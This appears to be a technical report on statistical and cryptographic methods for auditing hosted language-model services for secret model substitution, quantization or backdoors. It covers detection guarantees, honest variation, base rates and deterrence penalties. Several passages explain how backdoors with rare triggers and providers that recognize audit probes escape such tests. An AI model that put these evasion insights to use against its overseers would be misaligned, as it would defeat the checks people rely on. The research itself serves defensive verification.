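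The order of addition can depend on the number and type of chips, and on how many requests the server processes together. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a prompt can therefore produce different text when the server batches it with other requests, even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. A difference in the last bit matters only when two tokens are nearly tied, but one changed token can change the rest of the answer. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the probabilities of "know" and "have" were 49.75% and 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another.

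Researchers ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, the standard deviation of accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam was 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in 32-bit precision. The exam has only 30 questions, so the BF16 deviation is fewer than three questions, but it arose with the same weights and prompts.

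Serving software can make a larger difference. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five inference engines (programs that run a model) with a reference engine, holding the weights, prompts, chip and decoding settings constant. A DeepSeek model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, varied by 16.6 points between the best and worst engines. The Ollama engine disagreed with the reference on 27.37% of answers.

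That figure is a problem for any test based on average output distance. At temperature zero, a deterministic engine gives one fixed answer to each question, so the total variation distance between two engines is 1 wherever their answers differ. The average distance between these two engines is at least 0.27, while a provider that sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model moves the average by at most 0.1. A threshold loose enough to pass Ollama would also pass that provider. This was the most extreme pair, and Pape and colleagues trace part of the variation to default settings that a user could correct. For most engines, the log probabilities stayed within about 0.01 of the reference's up to the first differing token. Comparing probabilities instead of finished texts therefore makes most honest engines look much more alike.

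Decoding settings, such as the temperature, the cutoff for unlikely tokens and any repetition penalty, are another source of honest variation, and providers often leave them undocumented. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* reports that its test flagged a small temperature change in 8% of trials and a different base model in 78%, and presents this as evidence that the test is insensitive to honest retuning. However, the paper also counts changes in reasoning effort (how long the model reasons before answering) as honest, and the test flagged a move between minimal and high effort in 61% of trials.

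System prompts are harder to classify. A provider may add a line about the current date or one that changes the model's political opinions, and neither changes the weights. Ristea and Mavroudis include in a system's configuration any component that may materially affect the behaviour under evaluation. They treat the required degree of stability as a design choice, so somebody has to decide what is material for a given claim. Requiring no change would be unrealistic, because requests to one dated OpenAI model name returned 37 different configuration identifiers in two months.

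### The composite null

The verifier can formalize these allowances by listing a set C of honest configurations, each with its own combination of precision, software, decoding settings and prompt. Let P_c be the distribution of the audit data under configuration c. The null hypothesis is that the data come from P_c for some c in C. Statisticians call this a *composite null* because it contains many distributions. The false-alarm rate must be at most α for every configuration in C, since the verifier doesn't know which one an honest provider uses.

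The limit on the two error rates changes accordingly. For each c, the earlier argument gives α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P_c, Q), where Q is the distribution of the data from the perturbed model. The configuration closest to Q sets the strictest limit:

α + β ≥ 1 − min over c in C of TV(P_c, Q).

Adding a configuration to C either lowers that minimum or leaves it unchanged. A wider set of honest configurations therefore protects more providers from false accusations but cannot make cheating easier to detect.

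In the running example, the number of requests the auditor needs rises quickly as the range of honest variation widens. Distinguishing the served rate of 52% from the genuine 50% took about 6,800 requests. If honest changes of temperature and software can move the genuine rate anywhere between 49% and 51%, the auditor must distinguish 52% from 51%, which takes about 27,000 requests. If the honest range is 48% to 52%, the cheating provider looks exactly like an honest one on this feature, so the chance of catching it cannot exceed the false-alarm rate, however many requests the auditor sends.

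Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, encountered this problem with a test that counts suspicious answers. They simulated honest audits under 16 to 19 configurations. For each configuration, they found the count that at most 5% of audits exceeded, and they used the largest of these counts as the threshold. When the threshold had to cover every honest temperature at once, the test's power against 10% substitution fell to zero in three of four settings. First estimating the temperature from the answers restored much of the power. A provider that declares its configuration would narrow the set of honest configurations in the same way, if the auditor can check the declaration.

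### Tolerant testing

Listing every honest configuration is difficult, so a verifier may instead accept any served model within some distance of the reference. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021) study this approach, called *tolerant testing*, in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*. The verifier chooses two distances, ε₁ < ε₂. With high probability, the test must accept when the true distance is at most ε₁ and reject when it is at least ε₂. It may do either when the distance is between the two.

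The gap is unavoidable because no fixed number of samples lets an auditor accept every rate up to a limit and reliably reject every rate above it. If the auditor has promised to pass a provider whose rate is 51%, catching one whose rate is 51.01% would take about 270 million requests, and a rate even closer to 51% would take more.

Tolerance also raises the cost of the test. Let k be the number of possible answers. With ε₂ fixed and ε₁ = 0, the number of samples required grows in proportion to √k. With ε₁ = ε₂/2, it grows in proportion to k/log k. For a million possible answers these quantities are 1,000 and about 72,000, before constant factors. Between these cases, Canonne and colleagues show that the requirement is, up to a logarithmic factor,

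√k/ε₂² + (k/log k) × max{ε₁/ε₂², (ε₁/ε₂²)²}.

The cost of tolerance thus depends on ε₁/ε₂². Halving both distances doubles this ratio, although their proportion to each other stays the same. (The theorem measures distance as the sum of absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation distance.)

These worst-case results apply to tests that must work against any distribution. A test designed for a particular kind of substitute may need far fewer samples. The results still explain why auditors don't compare whole texts outcome by outcome, since a 50-token answer from a 100,000-token vocabulary has 10²⁵⁰ possible values. Practical tests reduce each answer to something much simpler, such as one token or a numerical score, and cannot detect changes that don't affect that simpler value.

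Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a test of this kind for toxicity. It scores the answers of both models and tolerates a distance of up to ε between the two distributions of scores. For a strict audit of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, they set ε to 0.0038, the distance that a change in sampling settings produced. In every repetition, the test flagged all five versions they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. As they raised ε to a maximum of 0.076, the distance to a version trained to refuse less, detection rates fell until the test accepted fine-tuned versions it had previously flagged.

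An adversary can also concentrate the permitted deviation on a few prompts. If the verifier accepts an average total variation distance of 0.01 to allow for rounding, a provider can match the reference model exactly on 99% of prompts and return anything on the other 1%. A backdoor whose trigger appears in one in a million prompts adds at most a ten-thousandth of that distance. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not designed to detect isolated changes such as backdoors. Defining honest variation as a list of permitted configurations excludes the backdoored model, but random probes are no more likely to find the trigger.

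### Whether 4-bit quantization counts as tampering

A weight stored in four bits can take only 16 values, usually multiplied by a scale shared with neighbouring weights. A four-bit copy of a model needs roughly a quarter of the memory of the 16-bit original. The change is detectable with every measure based on weights, and its effect on answers ranges from barely noticeable to serious, depending on the model and the quantization method.

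Researchers disagree about whether quantization is cheating. Cai and colleagues treat it as an attack. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* calls it a borderline case. *API-TAIL* counts 8-bit copies and one kind of 4-bit copy as honest configurations, but sets aside services that use another 4-bit format as special cases. A provider could therefore pass one audit and fail another with the same model, even if both auditors had unlimited data.

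The disagreement is about what the provider promised, so more data would not settle it. Serving an undeclared 4-bit copy breaches a contract that specifies 16-bit weights, even if no customer could notice. But a provider that advertises a 4-bit copy at a lower price can honestly serve it, even if the answers are worse. An auditor can estimate the distance between the two copies and how much statistical power is lost by tolerating both, but the parties have to choose which copies to allow.

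Whether a change of inference engine counts as honest variation should depend on what the reference model is for. Pape and colleagues found that changing the engine alone shifted the DeepSeek model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts by 8.9 percentage points. A customer buying cheap summaries may accept any engine, but a regulator who certified the model's resistance to such prompts has good reason to certify the model and engine together.

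A contract can also prohibit something the auditor cannot detect. When Cai and colleagues applied the test from *Model Equality Testing* to quantized copies of smaller models, its power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05. A customer who insists on 16-bit weights would need a more powerful test or evidence from the provider's hardware.

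## How a detection guarantee is defined

Once the verifier has chosen an adversary, a measure of perturbation and a set of honest configurations, it can state exactly what its test promises. Let C be the set of honest configurations, 𝒜 a class of adversaries, and δ the smallest perturbation the test has to catch. A test that uses at most N probes guarantees the error rates α and β if:

- for every configuration c in C, the test flags a provider running c with probability at most α
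- for every adversary in 𝒜 that causes a perturbation of at least δ, the test accepts with probability at most β.

Both probabilities come from the verifier's random choice of probes and the randomness of the model's answers, not from averaging over providers or attacks.

In the running example, the auditor counts a feature that appears in 50% of genuine answers. Suppose C contains only the declared configuration, and 𝒜 contains every provider that treats the auditor like any other customer and shows the feature at a fixed rate. If δ is two percentage points above the genuine rate, about 6,800 requests are enough to keep both α and β at 5%. The auditor only has to check the 52% case, because higher rates are easier to detect. The guarantee doesn't cover a provider that shows the feature in 51% of answers, or one that recognizes the auditor.

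### Why the statement needs every part

The guarantee must hold for every configuration because a threshold that suits one honest setup can fail on another. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* sets its threshold at the highest score among honest runs. The first 64 runs gave a threshold of 1.13. Another 48 runs, which varied the low-level arithmetic routines, raised it to 1.509, so the original threshold would have flagged at least one honest run. None of the 112 runs exceeds the new threshold, but the true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 2.64%, against a target of 1%. Confirming 1% with 95% confidence would take 299 honest runs without an alarm. That result would apply only to the mixture of setups in those runs, and the rate for the worst setup could be higher.

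The minimum perturbation δ is there because no test can catch arbitrarily small changes. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, study a detector that has to decide whether someone has poisoned a model's training data. They show that if an attacker poisons a share γ of N training samples, the average of the detector's two error rates is at least

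½ − (γN/2) × TV(P₀, P_b),

where P₀ is the distribution of clean samples and P_b that of poisoned ones. With 100 poisoned samples and a distance of 0.001, the average error is at least 45%, and guessing gives 50%. This holds even for a detector that knows both distributions exactly. Pichler and colleagues therefore require a minimum distance between P₀ and P_b.

They also distinguish detectors that know the attacker's distribution from detectors that don't. The first kind can use a different test for each attack. The guarantee above is harder to achieve because the verifier must choose one test that works against every attack in the class, and for some classes no such test exists.

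### Completeness and soundness

Computer scientists use the same two-part form for interactive proofs, in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. As *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility Gap Guarantees* summarizes it, the verifier accepts a true claim with probability at least 2/3 (*completeness*), and no prover strategy makes it accept a false claim with probability above 1/3 (*soundness*). Completeness limits the false-alarm rate α, and soundness limits the miss rate β, which cryptographers call the soundness error ε. An error rate of 1/3 is too high for an audit, but taking a majority vote over 23 independent runs brings both rates below 5%.

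The definition must be looser to allow for honest variation. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) applies the two distances of tolerant testing to proofs, and requires soundness whatever the prover does. Without a prover, the definition reduces to that of a *property tester*, an algorithm that inspects a small part of an object and decides whether the whole has some property. An audit based only on a model's answers is a property tester. However, a property tester examines a fixed object, and a provider can switch models between requests, so theorems about property testers apply only to providers that settle on one served model before the audit starts.

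Some definitions allow no false alarms. In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), the verifier accepts every true claim with probability 1 if the prover follows the protocol. That is reasonable for exact computations, but a check on a language model has to tolerate numerical noise. The meaning of "(δ, ε)-soundness" also varies between papers. *How to Avoid Debate* writes δ for the error and ε for the distance, while some papers on model verification do the reverse.

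### Every attack or the average attack

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) defines two kinds of soundness for a protocol in which the server commits to a record of its computation and the verifier checks a small sample of that record. *Full soundness* covers a server that may send any answer with any record. *Other-model soundness* covers a server that honestly runs a different model, drawn at random from a distribution of substitutes.

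The weaker guarantee has a proven bound. Let ε_sep be the probability that two models give very different answers but have similar internal records, and ε_tst the probability that the check misses a record that is far from the right one. A substitute can pass only in one of these two ways, so the soundness error, which is the average miss rate, is at most ε_sep + ε_tst. If each is 1%, the average miss rate is at most 2%. But the average can be 2% even if one substitute in 50 passes every time, and a provider that can test substitutes in private will pick that one.

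Anchuri and colleagues' argument extends to full soundness when the model gives a yes-or-no answer, since a cheating server can only flip that answer. For language models, they say a more sophisticated cheat can make the detection probability very low, and they leave full soundness as an open problem.

Full soundness, as they define it, is still an average over queries, so a backdoor with a rare trigger can go undetected, as it can under a limit on average output distance. A guarantee against backdoors has to hold for every query, or at least for the queries an attacker would choose.

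Experiments usually support a weaker claim than either kind of soundness. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces* reports that its test rejected all 17 attackers. If these were drawn at random from some population of attackers, up to 16% of that population could still plausibly escape detection. That figure doesn't strictly apply, because the attackers weren't drawn at random and some were deliberately difficult. The paper correctly limits its claim to the attackers it tested.

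### Small samples and computing power

A *finite-sample* guarantee holds for the stated number of probes, while an *asymptotic* guarantee holds only in the limit as the number of probes grows, so it can be badly wrong for a small audit. Suppose a strange character appears in 0.1% of the unaltered model's answers and the auditor collects 100 answers. The usual bell-curve approximation puts the 5% threshold at 0.62 occurrences, so the auditor flags the provider after seeing one. The real false-alarm rate is 9.5%, almost twice the stated 5%. An exact calculation would set the threshold at two occurrences, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%.

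Cryptographic guarantees are often asymptotic too. A probability is "negligible" if it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/λ as the security parameter λ (roughly the key length) grows. Getting a number for a particular key length requires estimating how much computation the best known attack takes.

*Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (2025) explains that computational soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power, while information-theoretic soundness holds against any prover. A scheme that is information-theoretically sound in its idealized form can become only computationally sound when implemented. For example, full soundness in Anchuri and colleagues' protocol holds against every adversary in the idealized version but only against efficient ones in the practical version, because an adversary with unlimited computing power could find two records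 that match the same commitment.

The bound from a statistical test of a model's answers holds against a provider with any amount of computing power, as long as the provider can't recognize the probes. In practice, that condition is much harder to justify than the assumption that nobody can break a standard hash function.

### One audit or a year of audits

The false-alarm rate α applies to a single audit, so the chance of a false alarm grows as audits are repeated. If an auditor tests an honest provider every day at an α of 1% and the audits are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97%. Keeping the yearly rate to 1% requires a daily rate of about 0.003%, which makes cheating harder to catch on any one day. Anytime-valid methods limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, however often the verifier checks.

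The same problem arises within a single conversation. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) tests whether a relay has switched models partway through a session by scoring each turn and combining the scores. Across 340 honest sessions, the false-alarm rate was 4.7% to 5.4% for individual turns, against a nominal 5%, and 2% to 7% for whole sessions. When the relay replaced each later turn with probability 25%, the test caught about 35% of sessions after eight audited turns. It caught 78% to 79% at 50% replacement and all of them at full replacement. In this experiment, the test also flagged up to 11% of honest sessions. A claim of "100% detection at a 5% false-alarm rate" would describe only full replacement, the easiest case, and would understate the false alarms.

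### Why an AUC is not a guarantee

Many papers summarize a detector by its AUC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen perturbed model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting half. It is useful for comparing detectors, but it does not fix a threshold, so it does not determine α or β.

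Two detectors with the same AUC of 0.95 can perform very differently at a low false-alarm rate. One might score 95% of perturbed models above every honest model and the other 5% below every honest model. It can then catch 95% of perturbed models with no false alarms. Another might score 5% of honest models above every perturbed model and the rest below every perturbed model. At any threshold with a false-alarm rate below 5%, it catches no perturbed models. An auditor who needs α = 1% could therefore use the first detector but not the second.

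The AUC also depends on which perturbed models the researchers included. Adding very different substitutes raises it without improving the test against similar ones.

*API-TAIL* reports its results in a form much closer to a guarantee. It gives the test's power, the rate at which it detects substitution, for a false-alarm limit of 10%, a substitution share of 10% and a budget of 200 queries. Power was 33% and 69% in two settings with a Qwen model as the reference, and 89% and 100% in two with a Gemma model. The highest false-alarm rate for any ordinary honest endpoint was 6.9%. These figures hold only for the endpoints and substitutes in the experiment, but they show how much power varies between settings, which a single AUC would not show.

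Some studies leave out one of the two error rates. Pichler and colleagues found that almost all the backdoor defences they reviewed were evaluated only on backdoored models, with no false-alarm rate reported for clean ones. A detector that flags every model would get a perfect score in such an evaluation.

### What a flag means when few providers cheat

Even a valid guarantee doesn't tell the auditor how likely it is that a flagged provider is cheating. That also depends on how common cheating is. Suppose one provider in 1,000 cheats, α is 1% and the power is 95%. Among 100,000 providers, 100 cheat and the test flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. The share of flagged providers that are cheating is

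95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 8.7%,

so about ten in every eleven accusations are false.

People often overlook this, a mistake statisticians call the *base-rate fallacy*. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson showed how it affects software that detects break-ins to computer networks. His example is a small installation with a million log entries a day and two intrusions, each leaving ten entries. At a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, only 66% of alarms would be real, even if the software caught every intrusive entry. He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits the usefulness of such software more than the detection rate does.

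The same pattern holds for model audits. Raising the power from 95% to 100% increases the share of accusations that are correct only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting α to 0.1% increases it to 49%, and cutting α to 0.01% increases it to 90%. If one provider in ten cheats, about 91% of the original test's accusations are already correct. Passing the test is informative at either base rate, but at the lower one nearly all providers were honest to begin with, and about one accepted provider in 20,000 is a cheat.

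*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that auditors can't ignore alarms but that acting on every one is costly, and it proposes waiting-time policies for responding to them. An auditor can do something similar by testing flagged providers a second time. If the two audits are independent, about 90 cheats and ten honest providers fail both, so 90% of the remaining accusations are correct. However, the overall miss rate rises from 5% to almost 10%. The second audit also doesn't help if the first false alarm had a lasting cause, such as an honest inference engine that the auditor had left out of C, because the provider would fail again.

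### Covert security

So far the aim has been a small miss rate β, but a much larger one can be acceptable if the provider fears being caught. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) turned this idea into a security definition for protocols in which several parties compute something together from private inputs. A *covert* adversary is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught. Earlier definitions assumed either that everyone follows the rules or that some parties will do anything at all.

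Their definition uses a *deterrence factor* ε. (This ε is a probability of being caught, so unlike a soundness error, a higher value is better.) They considered requiring that the honest parties catch any cheating adversary with probability at least ε. But an adversary that cheats in only 1% of runs can't be caught in more than 1% of them. They therefore require, roughly, that

Pr(caught) ≥ ε × Pr(cheating succeeds).

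Defining the deterrence factor per substituted answer lets a model audit's guarantee cover providers that substitute only some answers. Suppose an auditor recomputes a random 5% of answers and recognizes every substituted answer it checks. The deterrence factor is then 0.05 for each substituted answer, whatever share the provider substitutes. A provider that substitutes 14 answers has about an even chance of being caught, and one that substitutes 59 has a 95% chance.

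Aumann and Lindell's protocol illustrates how much work the weaker requirement saves. One party prepares two encrypted copies of the program that the two parties will run, and the other party opens one at random to inspect it. If one copy is rigged, the chance of catching it is one half. With ten copies, all but one of which are opened, the chance rises to 90%. In the variant that needs the least computation, the two-copy protocol takes only about twice the work of one that assumes everybody follows the rules.

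The definition of covert security also requires that the protocol almost never accuses an honest party. Otherwise, Aumann and Lindell note, a party caught cheating can blame an anomaly in the protocol. The base-rate calculation shows how believable that excuse would be after a statistical audit with an α of 1%. Such an audit can deter cheating, but it accuses honest parties too often to meet the definition.

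*Calling Out Cheaters* adds a certificate of cheating that the honest party can show to a judge and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. The paper argues that even a small deterrence factor is enough because cheaters fear public exposure. An auditor who holds only unsigned text from an API has no such certificate, since the provider can deny having sent the text.

### Paying for the truth

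Rational proofs replace the threat of punishment with a payment. Azar and Micali (2012), in *Rational Proofs*, design a reward R such that the prover's expected payment is highest when it reports the true answer:

E[R(x, f(x))] > E[R(x, y)] for every wrong answer y.

The verifier never checks the answer. It relies on the prover wanting as much money as possible.

In Azar and Micali's main example, the prover reports the share q of possible inputs that make a logical formula true. The verifier tries one random input and pays 1 + 2q − q² − (1 − q)² if the formula is true for it, or 1 + 2(1 − q) − q² − (1 − q)² if it is false. If the true share is p, a false report lowers the expected payment by 2(q − p)². An honest report therefore earns the most on average, but the penalty for a small error is small. An error of 0.1 lowers the expected payment by only 0.02, while the payment can be as high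 as 2. Azar and Micali assume that the prover has unlimited computing power at no charge. A model provider has to pay for computation, so the loss from a wrong answer must exceed what the provider saves by running a cheaper model.

### How large a penalty has to be

*ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a proposal for making supply-chain records accountable, gives the basic calculation. Suppose a cheat gains g if nobody catches it, and pays a penalty S with probability p. Its expected profit is (1 − p)g − pS, which is negative when

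S > ((1 − p)/p) × g.

If the chance p of being caught is 5%, the penalty S must exceed 19 times the gain g to deter cheating. If the cheater keeps the gain even when caught, S must exceed g/p, which is 20 times the gain.

The calculation leaves out false alarms. An honest provider also pays the penalty with probability α, so cheating raises the chance of a penalty only from α to p. The condition is then

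S > ((1 − p)/(p − α)) × g.

If an audit detects cheating with probability p = 5% and falsely flags an honest provider with probability α = 1%, the penalty must be almost 24 times the gain from cheating, g, to deter cheating. Honest providers then lose about a quarter of g per audit, on average, to false alarms. If p equals α, no penalty is large enough to deter cheating.

*ECO/CPO-DAG* assumes a single decision by a party that cares only about average profit, and says that repeated play can only strengthen deterrence. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) show in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* that repeated play can also weaken deterrence. They study services in which the provider posts a deposit and loses a fraction of it each time an audit catches it cheating. Suppose each round has a 1% chance of an audit, and a provider caught cheating loses 20% of its deposit.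 A deposit of 500 times the gain from one round of cheating makes the expected penalty equal to that gain. After one detection, the deposit falls to 400 times the gain and the expected penalty to 0.8 times the gain, so cheating is profitable on average in every later round. Taking the whole deposit after the first detection removes this incentive.

If the deposit is only partly at risk, it must be larger by a factor of at least 1 + γcs/(1 − γ), where c is the chance of an audit, s the fraction lost, and γ the weight the provider gives to the next round. Shang and colleagues use values of γ from 0.92 to 0.98, and at 0.95 the deposit must be about 4% larger. However, their own estimates of how often providers leave and of providers' cost of capital imply a γ of about 0.985 to 0.995, which would require a deposit 13% to 39% larger. The problem is therefore probably larger than the paper suggests,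 though a regulator could still fix it by requiring a bigger deposit.

A single breach can also produce gains over time. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026) shows that the penalty must then account for all later gains, discounted by a factor γ. If γ is 0.99 per day, a constant daily gain adds up to 100 times its daily value. If there is only one chance to catch the breach, with a 5% probability of success, the penalty would have to exceed 1,900 times the daily gain.

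### Where deterrence fails

Deterrence works best against a company that wants to save money and stay in business. Anchuri and colleagues rely on this when they argue that a low detection rate per query is enough, because a provider that routinely substitutes models will soon be caught and may face severe penalties. The argument doesn't apply to an adversary that is indifferent to the penalty. A court may have no power over a foreign state, and an employee who plans to leave may not care what happens to the company. A company with few assets can't pay a fine of 19 times a large gain, so that fine deters it no more than losing all its assets would.

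The calculation also compares the penalty with the adversary's gain and leaves out the victims' loss. Aumann and Lindell stress that their definition doesn't prevent successful cheating. That is tolerable when the harm is a slightly worse summary, since the customer can get a refund, but not when one altered answer can cause a death or give an attacker control of a power grid. With a 5% chance of detection, the first such attempt goes unnoticed 95% of the time, and detecting it afterwards doesn't undo the harm. Protection against such an attack requires a small β for every query the attacker might choose, and a check that finishes before anyone acts on the answer.

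## Theorems about tests that only query the model

An auditor who can only send prompts and read answers can't reduce the miss rate β below a limit that depends on how much the served answers differ from the reference model's and how many requests the auditor can send. Several theorems quantify this limit.

### The best possible test

Suppose the auditor knows the distribution P of data from an honest provider and the distribution Q of data from one particular perturbed model. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, for any false-alarm rate α, the most powerful test flags the provider when the *likelihood ratio* Q(data)/P(data) exceeds a threshold.

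The proof treats α as a limit on the total false-alarm probability. Adding an outcome x to the set that triggers a flag raises the false-alarm probability by P(x) and the power by Q(x). The auditor should therefore add outcomes in decreasing order of Q(x)/P(x) until the false-alarm probability reaches α. Any other set with the same false-alarm probability replaces some of these outcomes with ones that add less power per unit of false-alarm probability.

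In the running example, the provider answers 10% of requests with a cheaper model. If A is the cheaper model's distribution, the likelihood ratio for a single answer y is

Q(y)/P(y) = 0.9 + 0.1 × A(y)/P(y),

and the auditor multiplies the ratios of all the answers together. No answer can have a ratio below 0.9, so an answer typical of the reference model is only weak evidence of honesty. An answer that the reference model would never give makes the ratio infinite.

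Suppose an auditor checks only for the telltale feature, which appears in 52% of served answers instead of 50%. The auditor multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.04 for each answer with the feature and by 0.96 for each answer without it. The product depends only on how many answers have the feature, so counting them is the best test for that feature, and no other analysis of the same counts would reduce the 6,800 requests needed.

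Counting is also the best test if the true rate is 53% or 60%. Usually, though, the best test depends on Q, so the auditor has to guess which substitute the provider uses. A wrong guess reduces the test's power, but it doesn't raise the false-alarm rate if the auditor sets the threshold from P.

Honest variation makes P a set of distributions. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) studies tests in which both P and Q can be any member of a set, a problem that goes back to Huber in 1965. The solution is to find the pair that is hardest to tell apart, one distribution from each set, and build the likelihood ratio test for that pair. The test's error rates are no higher for any other members of the sets. In the earlier example with an honest range of 49% to 51%, the hardest pair is 51% and 52%. Some sets have no such pair, and the auditor then has no equally simple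 method.

### How quickly evidence accumulates

Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, starts from a simple bound on what repeated sampling can achieve. Let Pⁿ and Qⁿ be the distributions of n independent answers. Then

TV(Pⁿ, Qⁿ) ≤ n × TV(P, Q).

Since α + β is at least 1 − TV(Pⁿ, Qⁿ), any test needs

n ≥ (1 − α − β) / TV(P, Q).

In the running example, the distance for one answer is at most 0.1. With α at 1% and β at 5%, the right-hand side is 9.4, so a test with these error rates needs at least 10 requests. Varying the prompts doesn't lower this minimum, because the distances for different prompts add up and none exceeds 0.1.

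The true minimum is higher. An honest answer and a served answer can be generated together so that they are identical with probability 1 − TV, the highest probability possible. All n pairs then match with probability (1 − TV)ⁿ, and when they do, no test can distinguish the served answers from the honest ones. This argument, which Kontorovich uses to derive the simple bound, raises the minimum from 10 requests to 27. The mixture calculation from the start of the report raises it to 29 at these error rates, which is exactly the number needed by an auditor who recognizes every substituted answer.

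Now suppose the auditor recognizes a substituted answer only half the time, but never mistakes a genuine answer for a substitute. Each request then has a 5% chance of exposing the provider, and the auditor needs 59 requests for a 95% chance of catching it, since 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95.

The gap between 59 and 6,800 arises mainly because honest providers also produce the second clue. The total variation distance is 0.05 for the clue that never appears in genuine answers and 0.02 for the clue that rises from 50% to 52%, a factor of only 2.5. Kontorovich's proof contains an example with two pairs of coins. The coins in the first pair land heads 0% and 1% of the time, and those in the second land heads 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. The distance within each pair is 0.01 for a single toss. After 100 tosses, it is 0.63 for the first pair and at most 0.1 for the second.

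Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, give a formula that covers both cases. If a clue appears at rate p in honest answers and q in served answers, the distance after n answers is, up to a constant factor,

min{1, n|p − q|, √n|p − q| / √((p + q)(2 − p − q))}.

The distance grows in proportion to n while the clue is still unlikely to have appeared, and in proportion to √n after that.

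An auditor can quickly estimate how many requests a test needs from the Hellinger distance H, defined by H² = 1 − Σ √(P(y)Q(y)). A test with fixed, fairly low error rates needs on the order of 1/H² requests. This gives about 5,000 for the clue that rises from 50% to 52% and about 40 for the clue that rises from 0% to 5%, both close to the exact figures. Avital and colleagues show that the estimate can fail for tests only slightly better than guessing, and they give a formula for those tests.

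A second advantage of a clue that honest providers never produce is that it makes false alarms impossible, so the auditor needs requests only to reduce the miss rate, β. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) uses such a clue to show that the number of samples can depend on which of the two errors has to be small. The auditor needs 59 requests for a β of 5%, 90 for 1% and 135 for 0.1%. With the clue that rises to 52%, cutting the false-alarm rate, α, from 5% to 0.1% while leaving β at 5% roughly doubles the number of requests, from 6,800 to 14,000. An auditor who needs a very low false-alarm rate should therefore look hard for something the reference model never does.

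### When the substitute is unknown

An auditor who has no idea what the provider might be serving faces a problem called *identity testing*. The auditor knows the reference distribution exactly and has samples from the served distribution, which could be anything. The test must accept if the two are equal and reject if their total variation distance is at least δ. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability*, proved that, for k possible outcomes and a limit of β on both error rates, the number of samples required in the worst case is, up to a constant factor,

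(√(k log(1/β)) + log(1/β)) / δ².

With the error rates fixed, this is √k/δ² for large k.

The square root comes from the number of samples it takes to see the same outcome twice. Suppose the reference model picks uniformly from 100,000 tokens, while the served model picks uniformly from half of them. The distance is 0.5, which is large. An auditor who knows which half needs only five samples, because the reference model would draw all five from that half with a probability of 3%. But if the served half is random and the auditor doesn't know it, a list of tokens without repeats looks the same in both cases, and only repeats carry information. In 100 samples, the chance of at least one repeat is about 5% for the reference model and 9% for the served model. The sum α + β therefore can't fall below 0.9.

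For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, √k is about 316. Checking the next-token distribution of a single prompt would take on the order of 32,000 samples for a distance of 0.1, and about 3 million for a distance of 0.01. For complete 50-token answers, √k is 10¹²⁵.

Real next-token distributions are far from uniform, which makes them much easier to test. According to *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (2016), the uniform distribution is the worst case, and for any other reference distribution P an auditor can replace √k by

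(Σ P(y)^(2/3))^(3/2),

apart from logarithmic factors. If the reference model gives one token a probability of 90% and divides the rest evenly among 100 others, this equals 2.7 instead of 316. An auditor can therefore save a great deal by choosing prompts with few plausible next tokens.

Existing theory is less useful for testing whole answers. *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (2025) notes that researchers have paid very little attention to testing distributions over strings, which have no maximum length. Practical tests avoid the problem by simplifying each answer first. Zhu and colleagues, for example, convert each answer into a rank.

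A year of daily audits requires lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.003%. According to the formula of Diakonikolas and colleagues, the optimal test needs only about 1.5 times as many samples to do this when k is large. Running a weaker test several times and combining the verdicts would require about 2.3 times as many.

### From a change in weights to a change in tokens

Identity testing allows the served distribution to be anything. Chauvin and colleagues instead use the structure of a language model to work out which prompts and settings best reveal a small change in its weights. The altered weights are again θ₀ + εh, a step of size ε in direction h. The auditor sends the same prompt n times and looks only at the first token of each answer.

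Two quantities determine how visible the change is. The *Jacobian* J is a table of the rates at which each token's probability changes as each weight changes. To a first approximation, the change in weights moves the token probabilities from p₀ to p₀ + εJh. The auditor doesn't see these probabilities directly, only a sample of tokens, and the *Fisher information* measures how precisely a sample reveals them. It is the inverse of F, the matrix that describes the random variation in a single draw. Chauvin and colleagues combine the two in a signal-to-noise ratio:

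SNR²(h) = hᵀJᵀF⁻¹Jh.

This equals the sum over all tokens of (Jh)ⱼ²/pⱼ, the squared rate of change of each token's probability divided by that probability. A shift of a given size therefore adds more to the sum when it affects a rare token.

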